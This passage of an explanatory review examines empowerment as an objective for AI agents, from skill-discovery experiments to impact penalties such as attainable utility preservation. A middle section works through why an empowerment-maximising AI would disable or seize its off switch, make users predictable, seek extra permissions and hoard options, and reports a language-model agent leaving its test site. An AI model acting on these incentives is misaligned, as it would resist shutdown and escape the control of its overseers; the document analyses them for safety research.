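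Zhao and colleagues checked whether each method's empowerment estimates peaked where empowerment was known to peak, such as at the upright position of a pendulum. The rival methods they tested passed in simple systems but failed in more complicated ones.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of channel but measures empowerment around the actions the agent is planning to take. Earlier controllers estimated empowerment from small deviations from doing nothing, then used a separate rule to choose an action. The new controller simulates many plans, repeatedly adjusts them towards higher empowerment, carries out the first action of the result and then plans again.

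Researchers dropped a simulated hopping robot, which standard empowerment controllers had been unable to stabilise, so that it landed in a fallen position. Their controller got it up and kept it stable in a crouch. They had correctly predicted that the agent would seek control, but had apparently expected it to do so by standing straight. Crouching gave it more control.

Chung and colleagues' method is sensitive to the horizon, and a longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. The method also needs many simulated plans. They acknowledge that a controller with a well-designed task objective can often solve difficult problems with fewer plans.

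### From sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende's estimates are open-loop, so they miss any control that depends on looking first, as the staircase lamp does. Later researchers replaced the action sequence with a choice between policies that can react to what the agent sees. "Make sure the lamp ends up lit" and "make sure the lamp ends up dark" are two such policies, and choosing between them gives the full 1 bit of control. In closed-loop empowerment, the input to the channel is the choice of policy and the output is the resulting state.

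Two well-known methods for learning these policies are Variational Intrinsic Control (Gregor, Jimenez Rezende and Wierstra, 2017) and DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need" (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019). Both are methods of skill discovery, the search for a varied set of behaviours without a task. The algorithm draws a hidden code at random, and the policy chooses actions based on the code and its observations. A classifier then predicts the code from the states the agent reaches. The policy gets more reward when the prediction is right, so it learns a recognisably different behaviour, or skill, for each code. In Variational Intrinsic Control the classifier uses the state in which a skill ends, while in DIAYN it uses the states along the way.

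If the classifier can perfectly distinguish eight equally likely skills, the code carries 3 bits. This is the agent's effective empowerment, which is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of its starting state.

In the corridor of five cells, with a horizon of two steps, suppose one agent is in cell 1, at the end, and has learned to reach cells 1, 2 and 3. Its effective empowerment is 1.58 bits, which equals the potential empowerment of cell 1. A second agent is in the middle cell but has learned to reach only the two ends, so it has 1 bit of effective empowerment and 2.32 bits of potential empowerment. The first agent would have to move to gain more control, because it has nothing left to learn where it is. The second is already in the best cell and needs to learn more skills.

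Most skill discovery methods address only the second agent's problem. They usually start each attempt from roughly the same state and learn what the agent can do from there. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the two problems with a hiker on a mountain. A policy that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because trails lead down from it in every direction. Policies that maximise effective empowerment walk down the different trails.

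### Going where the skills are

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains one policy to carry out skills and another to find good places to start them. In each episode, the second policy moves the agent to a starting point, and the first then carries out a skill drawn at random. The second policy is rewarded according to how well the classifier can identify skills from that starting point. The classifier learns by picking out the skill's code from among wrong ones, a contrastive method also used to train assistants.

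Ji and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When they computed empowerment over all 42 variables, including the ant's joints, the ant walked to the centre and its skills spread out in different directions. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it. In another test, a robotic gripper moved behind three cubes, stayed there, and used its skills to knock them in different directions.

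They compared SEE with the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues. Agents using the older methods barely moved in the first arena and did not consistently approach the ball in the second. One of them sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the agent should have had less control. The agents disturbed the cubes but did not stay close to them. The comparisons used only three to five training runs per method, but the difference in behaviour was large.

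The most ambitious test used a fast version of Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers. After a billion training steps without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt. Ji and colleagues cite about 5.5 as the best result for earlier exploration methods with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools and killed or dodged zombies. Early in training, it learned to build a crude house out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

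This is the best evidence so far that empowerment can produce varied, sensible behaviour in a large world. However, Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in Crafter over the inventory alone. They explain that an agent with empowerment over its own health would value being able to lower it. This is a reasonable precaution, but many of the game's achievements involve collecting or making things, so measuring control over the inventory already points the agent towards them. The house and the fights each come from a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than the achievement count, which is averaged over five runs.

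The measured number of bits did not reliably indicate success. With all 42 variables included, one version of SEE learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, and scored highly without doing anything useful. A more flexible classifier made training less stable for a similar reason. Ji and colleagues therefore also tracked physical quantities, such as the distance between the ant and the ball.

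### Does it help with later tasks?

The bootstrapping claim is that an agent can balance or build without reward, and that doing so makes it better at tasks it receives later.

In a second pendulum experiment, Jung and colleagues had the agent learn from experience how the pendulum moved. To encourage exploration, they raised the score of actions whose effects it could not yet predict. The agent was balancing the pendulum consistently after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm given an explicit reward for keeping the pendulum upright, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely the researchers divided the possible states into cells, although it performed somewhat better in the end. The comparison overstates empowerment's advantage, because RMAX had to find the reward as well as learn the motion, and it couldn't generalise from one cell to the next. Empowerment also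 happened to favour the upright position that the task required.

Chung and colleagues more directly tested empowerment combined with a task. They rewarded their controller only when a pendulum was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. With this reward alone, the controller never succeeded because it almost never encountered the reward. The table gives the percentage of time the pendulum spent upright after the initial swing, with empowerment alone and with both objectives. Each row shows one of four ways of generating candidate plans.

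| Planning method | Single pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50 → 95 | 22 → 79 | 0 → 0 |
| Predictive sampling | 49 → 78 | 81 → 100 | 0 → 86 |
| Cross-entropy method | 59 → 100 | 76 → 99 | 3 → 46 |
| Path integral control | 23 → 93 | 24 → 60 | 0 → 0 |

The combination did much better than either objective alone in most cases, though with two of the four planning methods it never got the double pendulum upright. Empowerment evidently brought the controller close enough to the goal for the reward to guide it from there. But the goal was again a position with high empowerment, so we learn little about how the combination would do with other goals.

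*The Geometry of Empowerment* considers arbitrary goals. Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment are central in a precise sense, which gives a theoretical basis for the correlation found in 2008. Potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every pattern of future states the agent could bring about, where the distance between patterns is how easily they can be told apart. In a small grid world with a key that opened up new areas, the agent fetched the key and then went to the middle of the enlarged world.

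They then suppose an agent must choose one of its existing skills after learning what the reward is. If the reward for each state is random and independent, and no state is favoured in advance, the average reward from the best skill is at least about 0.34 per bit of the skills' mutual information, on their scale. So in worlds with a finite number of states, empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task.

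However, more empowerment doesn't always mean better adaptation. Suppose one state gives an agent two options that always work, and another gives it three options that each succeed 80% of the time and otherwise lead to one of the other two results. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66 bits. If the rewards for the results are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best choice earns 0.56 on average in the first state and 0.59 in the second, because the benefit of a third possible result outweighs the lost reliability.

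The theorem gives no guarantee in continuous worlds. A robot that could place its finger on any of a thousand distinguishable points within one millimetre would have about 10 bits of empowerment, but the points are equivalent for almost any practical purpose. The theorem also gives no guarantee if the likely rewards depend on things the agent can hardly affect. Both conditions are common in practice, so the theorem offers limited support for the hope that empowerment prepares an agent for whatever its users will want.

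The theorem also concerns choosing among skills the agent already has, not learning a new task faster. A better test would train agents on empowerment, give them a range of tasks that empowerment does not already favour, and compare their learning times with those of agents that start from scratch. Neither Jung and colleagues nor the three 2026 papers report such a test. All their experiments are also simulated, which matters because the methods need so much experience. A physical robot acting ten times a second would need more than three years to take the billion steps that SEE took in Crafter, and it would have to survive its early mistakes.

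## What an AI that maximises its own empowerment would do

The empowerment-seeking agents described so far balanced poles, kicked balls and built shelters in simulations where nobody could switch them off. Few experiments have put such an agent in a world it shares with others, so predictions about how a more capable AI would pursue the same objective among people rest mostly on the formula. These predictions don't require the AI to be hostile, only that it maximises empowerment competently, models the people around it, and has a horizon long enough to cover what they might do.

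### The off switch

Once an agent is switched off, every action sequence has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes this point about any terminal state (one the agent can't leave) and treats it as an advantage of empowerment, since an agent that keeps its options open will also tend to stay alive. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) reaches the less welcome conclusion that, under nearly every definition of power, a power-seeking AI will avoid shutdown.

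The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and don't come from an experiment. Suppose an agent can bring about any of eight outcomes while it is running, and only one when it is off. A person is about to decide whether to switch it off, and does so half the time whatever the agent does. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected empowerment is

½ × log₂ 8 + ½ × log₂ 1 = 1.5 bits

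If it disables the switch first, it has 3 bits. An agent that maximises expected empowerment will therefore disable the switch. It would do so even if that left it with only three of its eight outcomes, because log₂ 3 is 1.58 bits, still more than it would expect from leaving the switch alone. If the chance of shutdown were only 1%, leaving the switch alone would score 2.97 bits, and the agent would still disable it if doing so removed none of its outcomes.

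The agent loses empowerment here because somebody else controls the switch. If the person switched the agent off only when it asked, being off would be a ninth outcome it could choose, and its empowerment would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, more than with no switch. So the formula gives the agent a reason to take control of the switch, but not necessarily to destroy it. It gives no such reason if the horizon ends before the person decides, or if the agent's model leaves out the switch.

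Experiments support part of this argument. The simulated bicycle had zero empowerment once it fell, and the agent kept it upright. None of the experiments above included an off switch, so we can only infer that an agent would also avoid being switched off. The inference matters because, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues, an AI that sought power in other ways but didn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage before people noticed and switched it off.

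Most arguments about shutdown treat survival as a means to some other goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". An agent that only wants to fetch coffee may stop objecting to shutdown once the coffee has arrived, but an agent that maximises empowerment never would. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a theoretical paper on a variant of AIXI, likewise argues that an agent can seek power because of the drive for empowerment itself, and not only because power helps it earn reward.

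An agent that avoids shutdown would not necessarily disempower people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises well-known work on agents with ordinary rewards for moving from the first claim to the second without an extended argument. The argument is more direct for an agent that maximises its own empowerment, because other people's free choices reduce its score.

### Other people as noise

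Anything that affects an agent's observations, and that the agent can neither control nor foresee, lowers the capacity of its channel. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies this to several agents at once. It treats each agent's own actions as the signal and everyone else's as interference. With a single direction of control, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + J))

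where S is the power of the agent's own effect on what it observes, N is the sensor noise and J is the interference from others. If S is 3, N is 1 and J is 2, the agent has half a bit of empowerment. Without the interference, it has a full bit. It would have to triple S to gain as much while the others remained free to act.

An agent can also reduce this noise without removing people's influence. In the staircase example, where someone upstairs sets their switch at random, you gain 1 bit if you look at the lamp before you act, the same as if you disconnect their switch. An agent could therefore benefit from watching people and learning to predict them, which may be harmless. It could also make them easier to predict. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) gives the example of a language agent that forces its user into a narrow protocol, so that it can predict the user's answer without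 working out what the user intends. The formula scores these methods equally if they remove the same amount of noise.

In a small experiment, the multi-agent study simulated two pendulums, each with its own motor, whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent tried to maximise its control over its own angle, looking 1.3 seconds ahead. When one motor was much stronger, that agent tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one in place. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could get upright together. Both agents then had high empowerment, but generally less than in the cases where one agent dominated.

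Of these results, this one comes closest to an agent gaining control at another's expense, though it is weak evidence about people. Each agent chose its actions as if the other would do nothing, so the stronger one didn't plan to restrain its neighbour. The comparison also covers motors of different strengths, which could explain some of the difference in scores. The experiment does establish that domination can come from an objective that doesn't mention the other agent.

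Csaky also shows that an agent's influence over its environment can limit how much it responds to others. If everything that passes between an agent and its environment goes through an interface of at most b bits, then the influence of its actions on its observations, plus the influence of its observations on its actions, cannot exceed b bits. An agent that used 9 bits of a 10-bit interface to steer its surroundings could let at most 1 bit of what it observed, including any corrections from people, affect its behaviour. The limit matters only for narrow interfaces, and it applies to the influence an agent actually exerts, whereas potential empowerment is the influence it could exert.

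### Steering observations instead of the world

Under the 2005 definition, an agent could also raise its score without gaining any control over the outside world. Csaky distinguishes three quantities. In a world without randomness, each is the base-2 logarithm of a count:

- observation empowerment counts the final sensor readings the agent can produce
- state empowerment counts the final states of the world it can produce
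- interface empowerment counts the conditions it can bring about in the link between itself and the world, such as a clear line of sight or permission to use a database

If the sensor settings are fixed and each reading depends only on the state of the world, observation empowerment can't exceed state empowerment, because one state can't produce two readings. The two kinds of empowerment are equal only if the sensor can tell the reachable states apart. For an agent in the middle of the five-cell corridor, replacing the coarse sensor with the exact one would raise observation empowerment from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, although the agent could still reach only the same five cells. An agent that could upgrade its own sensors would have a reason to do so even if this gave it no more influence over anything else.

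The inequality no longer holds if the agent can adjust its sensors as it goes, or write directly to its sensor record. The AIBO robot's empowerment came entirely from tilting its head, which moved nothing in front of it. A program that could write any 20-bit number into its own sensor record would have 20 bits of empowerment without affecting anything outside itself.

As a remedy, Csaky considers counting only control that passes through a change in the environment. This rules out writing to the sensor record but not placing a screen in front of the camera, because the screen is part of the environment. Measuring states instead of observations fails for the same reason. An agent that can show a million different patterns on a screen has about 20 bits of control over the state of the world, but might have only 3 bits over what its designers care about.

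Csaky's settable-distractor benchmark tests this problem. The agent can either inspect a hidden 4-bit quantity that it will need later, or take control of an irrelevant 8-bit variable. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the irrelevant variable, so it has to guess the hidden quantity and succeeds only 6.2% of the time. Csaky's alternative objective gives no credit for controlling a variable unless changing it would help the agent learn the hidden quantity or affect the value of the task. With this objective, the agent succeeds every time.

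Csaky constructed the benchmark to separate the two objectives and specified the relevant quantity in advance, so it was bound to produce this result. The paper is a working draft, but these results are simple enough to check by hand. It is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that more bits of control must mean more useful control. The proposed repair requires a designer to decide which facts are relevant, which Csaky acknowledges is a normative choice, and this removes much of the universality that made empowerment attractive.

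An AI preoccupied with its own screen could still do harm, because it would have a reason to protect the screen and its power supply, and to stop people from switching it off. Interface empowerment could also bring it into conflict with people. Csaky proves that an agent needs control over a condition of its interface if it can learn a hidden fact only after changing that condition. For software, these conditions include authorisation and access rights, so a drive for better observations could lead an agent to seek more permissions.

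### Options that the agent never uses

Because potential empowerment doesn't reward an agent for using its options, the agent may hoard them. Suppose it has a voucher that it can exchange for any one of eight tools, each with only one use. The voucher gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If it exchanges the voucher and has no further choices, its empowerment falls to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment would keep the voucher unless it could exchange it for something that offered more options.

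It would also keep trying to gain options. Going from 8 options to 16 adds one bit of empowerment, and so does going from 8 million to 16 million. Each extra option therefore adds less than the last, but more options always raise the score unless the agent's world, sensors or horizon limit it. The experiments are consistent with an agent seeking and keeping control, as the controllers that balanced the pole and held the hopping robot in a crouch found positions with a lot of control and stayed there. They don't show how far an agent would go to acquire resources.

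If an agent were instead rewarded for effective empowerment, it would use its options, as Ji and colleagues' agents did when they kicked the ball in different directions. But those agents drew their skills at random, and the objective did not reward them for settling on the direction somebody wanted.

Designers can deal with this by adding a reward for a task, but then they have to decide how much each bit of empowerment counts against that reward. Suppose using the voucher earns a reward of 10 but loses 3 bits of empowerment. If each bit counts for 2, the agent loses 6 to gain 10, so it uses the voucher. If each bit counts for 4, it would lose 12, so it keeps the voucher. The right weight depends on the task, and a weight that works for a voucher worth 3 bits may be wrong for one worth 10 bits. This brings back some of the hand-tuning that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

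### Avoiding collisions and organising groups

The same preference for keeping options open can make a robot safer. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, used it to train simulated robots to reach a destination without hitting anything. Their reward is

r = r_task × log(c × V)

where r_task rises as the robot gets closer to its destination, V is the volume of space it could reach without a collision, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. They use a volume because channel capacity is infinite in a continuous world without noise. If one adds a small amount of noise that is the same everywhere, capacity becomes the logarithm of the reachable volume minus a constant, so the two rank states in the same order.

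The program estimates V for a drone by simulating 150 possible one-second flights and subtracting the region where flights end in collisions from the region the drone could otherwise reach. A drone flying fast towards a wall scores worse than one hovering in the same place, because fewer of its possible flights avoid the wall. A smaller c makes the drone more cautious, because it then needs more free space before the logarithm turns positive.

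In a simple maze, a robot trained on the ordinary task reward took a short, narrow path and collided more often than one trained on the new reward, which took a longer, wider path. Daubt and Redder then tested drones on 100 maps with obstacles. The drone trained without empowerment succeeded on 82% of the maps. Those trained with it succeeded on 89% when c was 10, 92% when c was 1 and 99% when c was 0.5. The most successful drone took 7.63 seconds on average to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.56 seconds for the drone trained without empowerment, but spent about 86% less time within 10 centimetres of a wall.

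These are large improvements for a small delay, but Daubt and Redder tested only in simulation and did not run significance tests or compare their method with other methods for safe training. The drone avoids crashing for the same reason the agent in the earlier example disables its off switch, which is to keep its ability to act. But the drone has a destination, looks only one second ahead and measures its control over where it can fly, so it has little opportunity to gain empowerment in ways its designers would object to.

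Groups of agents can also organise themselves without instructions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports an experiment with a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn to match their neighbours' direction. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost much of its ability to steer independently. When the agents could also control how they turned, and each maximised control over its own heading, they formed a band containing two streams travelling in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed much higher than in the ordinary flock.

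The result is orderly, but it may not count as cooperation. It also depends on the sensor. In earlier work, by contrast, agents maximised the number of different views they could reach, and moved together in one direction.

The agents behaved differently again when some of them maximised another agent's empowerment. With the linked pendulums, a helper enabled its partner to get upright even though the partner's motor was too weak to do so alone. In a flock of 100, every agent except a chosen leader maximised the leader's empowerment. These agents aligned with each other while the leader moved against them, so the leader gained control and the others gave up freedom to choose their direction.

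### Estimating the empowerment of language model agents

All of these agents had a few motors or a short list of moves. Language model agents, which act by writing text and using software tools, are closer to the systems that worry alignment researchers. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment from records of what such agents did. The agents are pursuing ordinary tasks, so the study examines whether one can measure their control and doesn't test what they would do if they maximised it.

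EELMA first converts the text of each state and action into a list of numbers. It then trains networks to pick out the state that really followed from among states taken from other records. They make one prediction from the current state alone and another from the current state and the action. The difference between the two scores approximates

log [p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s)]

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is a later state. This is how much knowing the action improves the prediction, and its average is the mutual information.

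Song and colleagues first checked the method in two text games small enough to calculate empowerment directly. One was a grid with movable boxes and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The typical error was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the puzzle. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and the agents also performed worse. When they asked a language model to estimate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the data, its answers were 10 to 25 times too high.

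Song and colleagues then used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Across four models, empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four sites, with coefficients from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visited, correlated with reward at 0.16 at most.

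The exceptions matter more for safety than the averages. In a customer-service test where the models passed only 3–7% of tasks, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they made many invalid requests and got a variety of error messages back. On the imitation Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in about 40% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit, which increased its measured empowerment even though it did badly on the tasks. The higher score was misleading as a measure of competence, but it would have been useful as a warning that the agent had gone beyond its intended boundaries. The model seems to have confused the two sites, and there is no sign that it was trying to escape.

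*Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the project's original plan from MATS, a research training programme in AI alignment, proposed using the method this way. An agent that gained extra system privileges would show a rise in empowerment, even if nobody had listed those privileges as things to watch for. Song and colleagues tested the idea by requiring agents to find a username and password before they could use a shop's administration page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The difference was statistically significant, although the negative figure reflects estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative.

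This shows that EELMA can flag a moment when an agent gains access, but the agent had to log in to do its task, so the flag doesn't show that it was seeking power. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment needn't mean power-seeking. Their measure also leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, and it counts options without regard to their value. In their example, one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

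A low empowerment estimate isn't reassuring either, because EELMA estimates effective empowerment. An agent that had obtained a password but hadn't yet used it could score low while its potential empowerment was high. To detect power-seeking, researchers would need to offer agents more control than a task requires and see whether they take it.

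## Attempts to limit an agent's empowerment, from 2016

If an agent's control over its surroundings is dangerous, a designer could subtract empowerment from the reward for a task, so that the agent prefers ways of doing the task that give it less control. Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as a way to limit side effects, meaning damage to things the reward doesn't cover. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot doesn't plan to use the water there, they would prefer it not to be in a position to do damage so easily.

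### Subtracting empowerment from the reward

At each step, the agent would receive

r − β × E

where r is the reward for the task, E is the agent's empowerment and β is a weight that the designer chooses. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and one with a key has more, so the penalty would discourage the agent from picking up the key unless the task made it worthwhile.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that penalizing empowerment would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its effects are. Suppose the agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. The button has two possible results, so it gives the agent only 1 bit of empowerment. But if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent has the maximum possible empowerment, because each sequence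 of actions produces different notes. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, the maximum is 23.2 bits. The penalty would therefore give the agent far more reason to avoid the note-taker than to avoid the button. This is a particular problem if the note-taker is an engineer supervising the agent.

The penalty can also encourage destruction. In another of their examples, the agent destroys a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Suppose a robot can leave a room in eight arrangements, each with the vase broken or intact. It has 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits of empowerment. Once it has broken the vase, it has eight outcomes, or 3 bits. If the penalty is 0.1 per bit per step, breaking the vase reduces the total penalty by 10 over the next 100 steps. Switching itself off would reduce it by 40, so the robot would choose that over working with the vase intact if the reward for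 the job were less than 40.

Amodei and colleagues still thought variants were worth exploring, because such a simple measure captured a very general notion of influence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggested minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment. The agent could then keep harmless options, such as moving a chair and putting it back. But breaking the vase would still remove a destructive option, so the agent would presumably still have a perverse incentive to break it.

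### Choosing which outcomes count

The 2017 forum post *Minimizing Empowerment for Safety* returned to the idea. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that only some dimensions of the future should be constrained. Suppose the cleaning robot has 3 bits of control over the furniture and 1 bit over the electricity supply. A penalty on all 4 bits gives it three times as much reason to stop moving the furniture as to avoid the button. If the penalty covers only the electricity supply, the robot can tidy freely and still has a reason to avoid the button.

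To choose the dimensions, though, a designer would have to foresee which kinds of control are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues were looking for a general penalty because it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) took the opposite approach, with a list so long that almost any large effect would change something on it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the method as tracking perhaps billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would try to keep these features close to the values they would have had if nobody had ever switched it on.

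Each item on a long list still needs a weight. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that designers could learn weights from human feedback. The weights would then depend on who gives the feedback, so bystanders who aren't consulted could lose things that only they value.

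### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own penalty doesn't try to reduce the agent's control. It penalises the agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to a state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and each step needed multiplies it by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. With a factor of 1, reachability depends only on the chance of ever getting there, so reversible changes are not penalized.

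Relative reachability penalizes some losses that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss. Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could reach states 1 to 8 from the baseline but can now reach states 3 to 10. Its empowerment is 3 bits in both cases, but the relative reachability penalty is 0.2, because the agent has lost access to two of the ten states. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent's empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi is gone.

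The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a person waiting to eat it. Eating it would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent took the sushi off the belt, although this didn't help with its task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It prevents interference, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can cause offsetting. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With discounted reachability, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

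A third baseline, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at this step only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline also contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided interference and offsetting. It also led the agent to push a box to the side instead of into a corner, where the agent could not have retrieved it.

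These tests used tiny worlds, and the researchers tried eight weights for the penalty and kept the one that performed best according to the designer's true preferences. A designer who could measure those preferences would not need the penalty. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld.

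### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline as part of attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Their penalty measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer can generate at random:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The division makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

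For example, suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals, a total of 20. If it shoves a crate into a corner, it could earn 7, 6 and 5. The absolute changes are 3, 0 and 1, so the penalty is 4/20, or 0.2. Multiplied by the researchers' default λ of 0.67, this takes 0.134 from the agent's reward. If the shove earns 0.1 on the task, its net value is −0.034. A slower move that earned 0.05 and left the auxiliary goals unaffected would be better.

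Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent that preserved its ability to pursue random goals would also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody had specified it. This is plausible because abilities tend to go together. A robot with a broken arm, for example, does worse at most tasks. In the experiments, preserving the ability to pursue five random goals was enough. Turner had no formal explanation for this, and later developed his theorems on power-seeking partly to find one.

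AUP addresses both of the 2016 objections in principle. Cutting off power to a million homes would affect every auxiliary goal that depends on electricity, so a larger effect can incur a larger penalty. Destroying a vase changes what the agent can do, so it incurs a penalty instead of avoiding one. But AUP only protects against effects that change the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

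The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that the agent doesn't resist correction. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent increases its ability to achieve almost any goal by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. The researchers compared several versions in five gridworlds, and the table shows which achieved the best outcome in each.

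| Method | Crate pushed into corner | Person bumped | Off switch disabled | Vase rescued, then returned to belt | Pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
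| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, one-step comparison | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Krakovna and colleagues also found that penalising only losses led agents to disable the switch under the inaction baseline. The two papers' results differ for the starting-state baseline, under which Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone.

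The one-step version failed because it missed delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to remain switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the off switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the one-step version treats waiting as almost as good for that goal as disabling the switch immediately. Turner and colleagues calculate an unscaled penalty of 1 for disabling it immediately. The penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996, if the comparison were with being shut down. Full AUP therefore simulated doing nothing for several more steps after each choice. By the end, the agent was still running if it had disabled the switch and shut down if it had not, so the penalty reflected that difference.

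The penalty's weight, λ, has a narrow useful range. In these gridworlds, the episode ended when the agent reached its goal. The agent could then no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, or 0.33 by default. With λ above 1, the agent never finished.

### Results in the Game of Life

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells and was not told to leave green cells alone. The researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns.

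Learning many auxiliary goals would have taken too much data, so the agent had only one. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward under AUP | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
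|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | higher than PPO | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create cells, more green cells | lower than PPO | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

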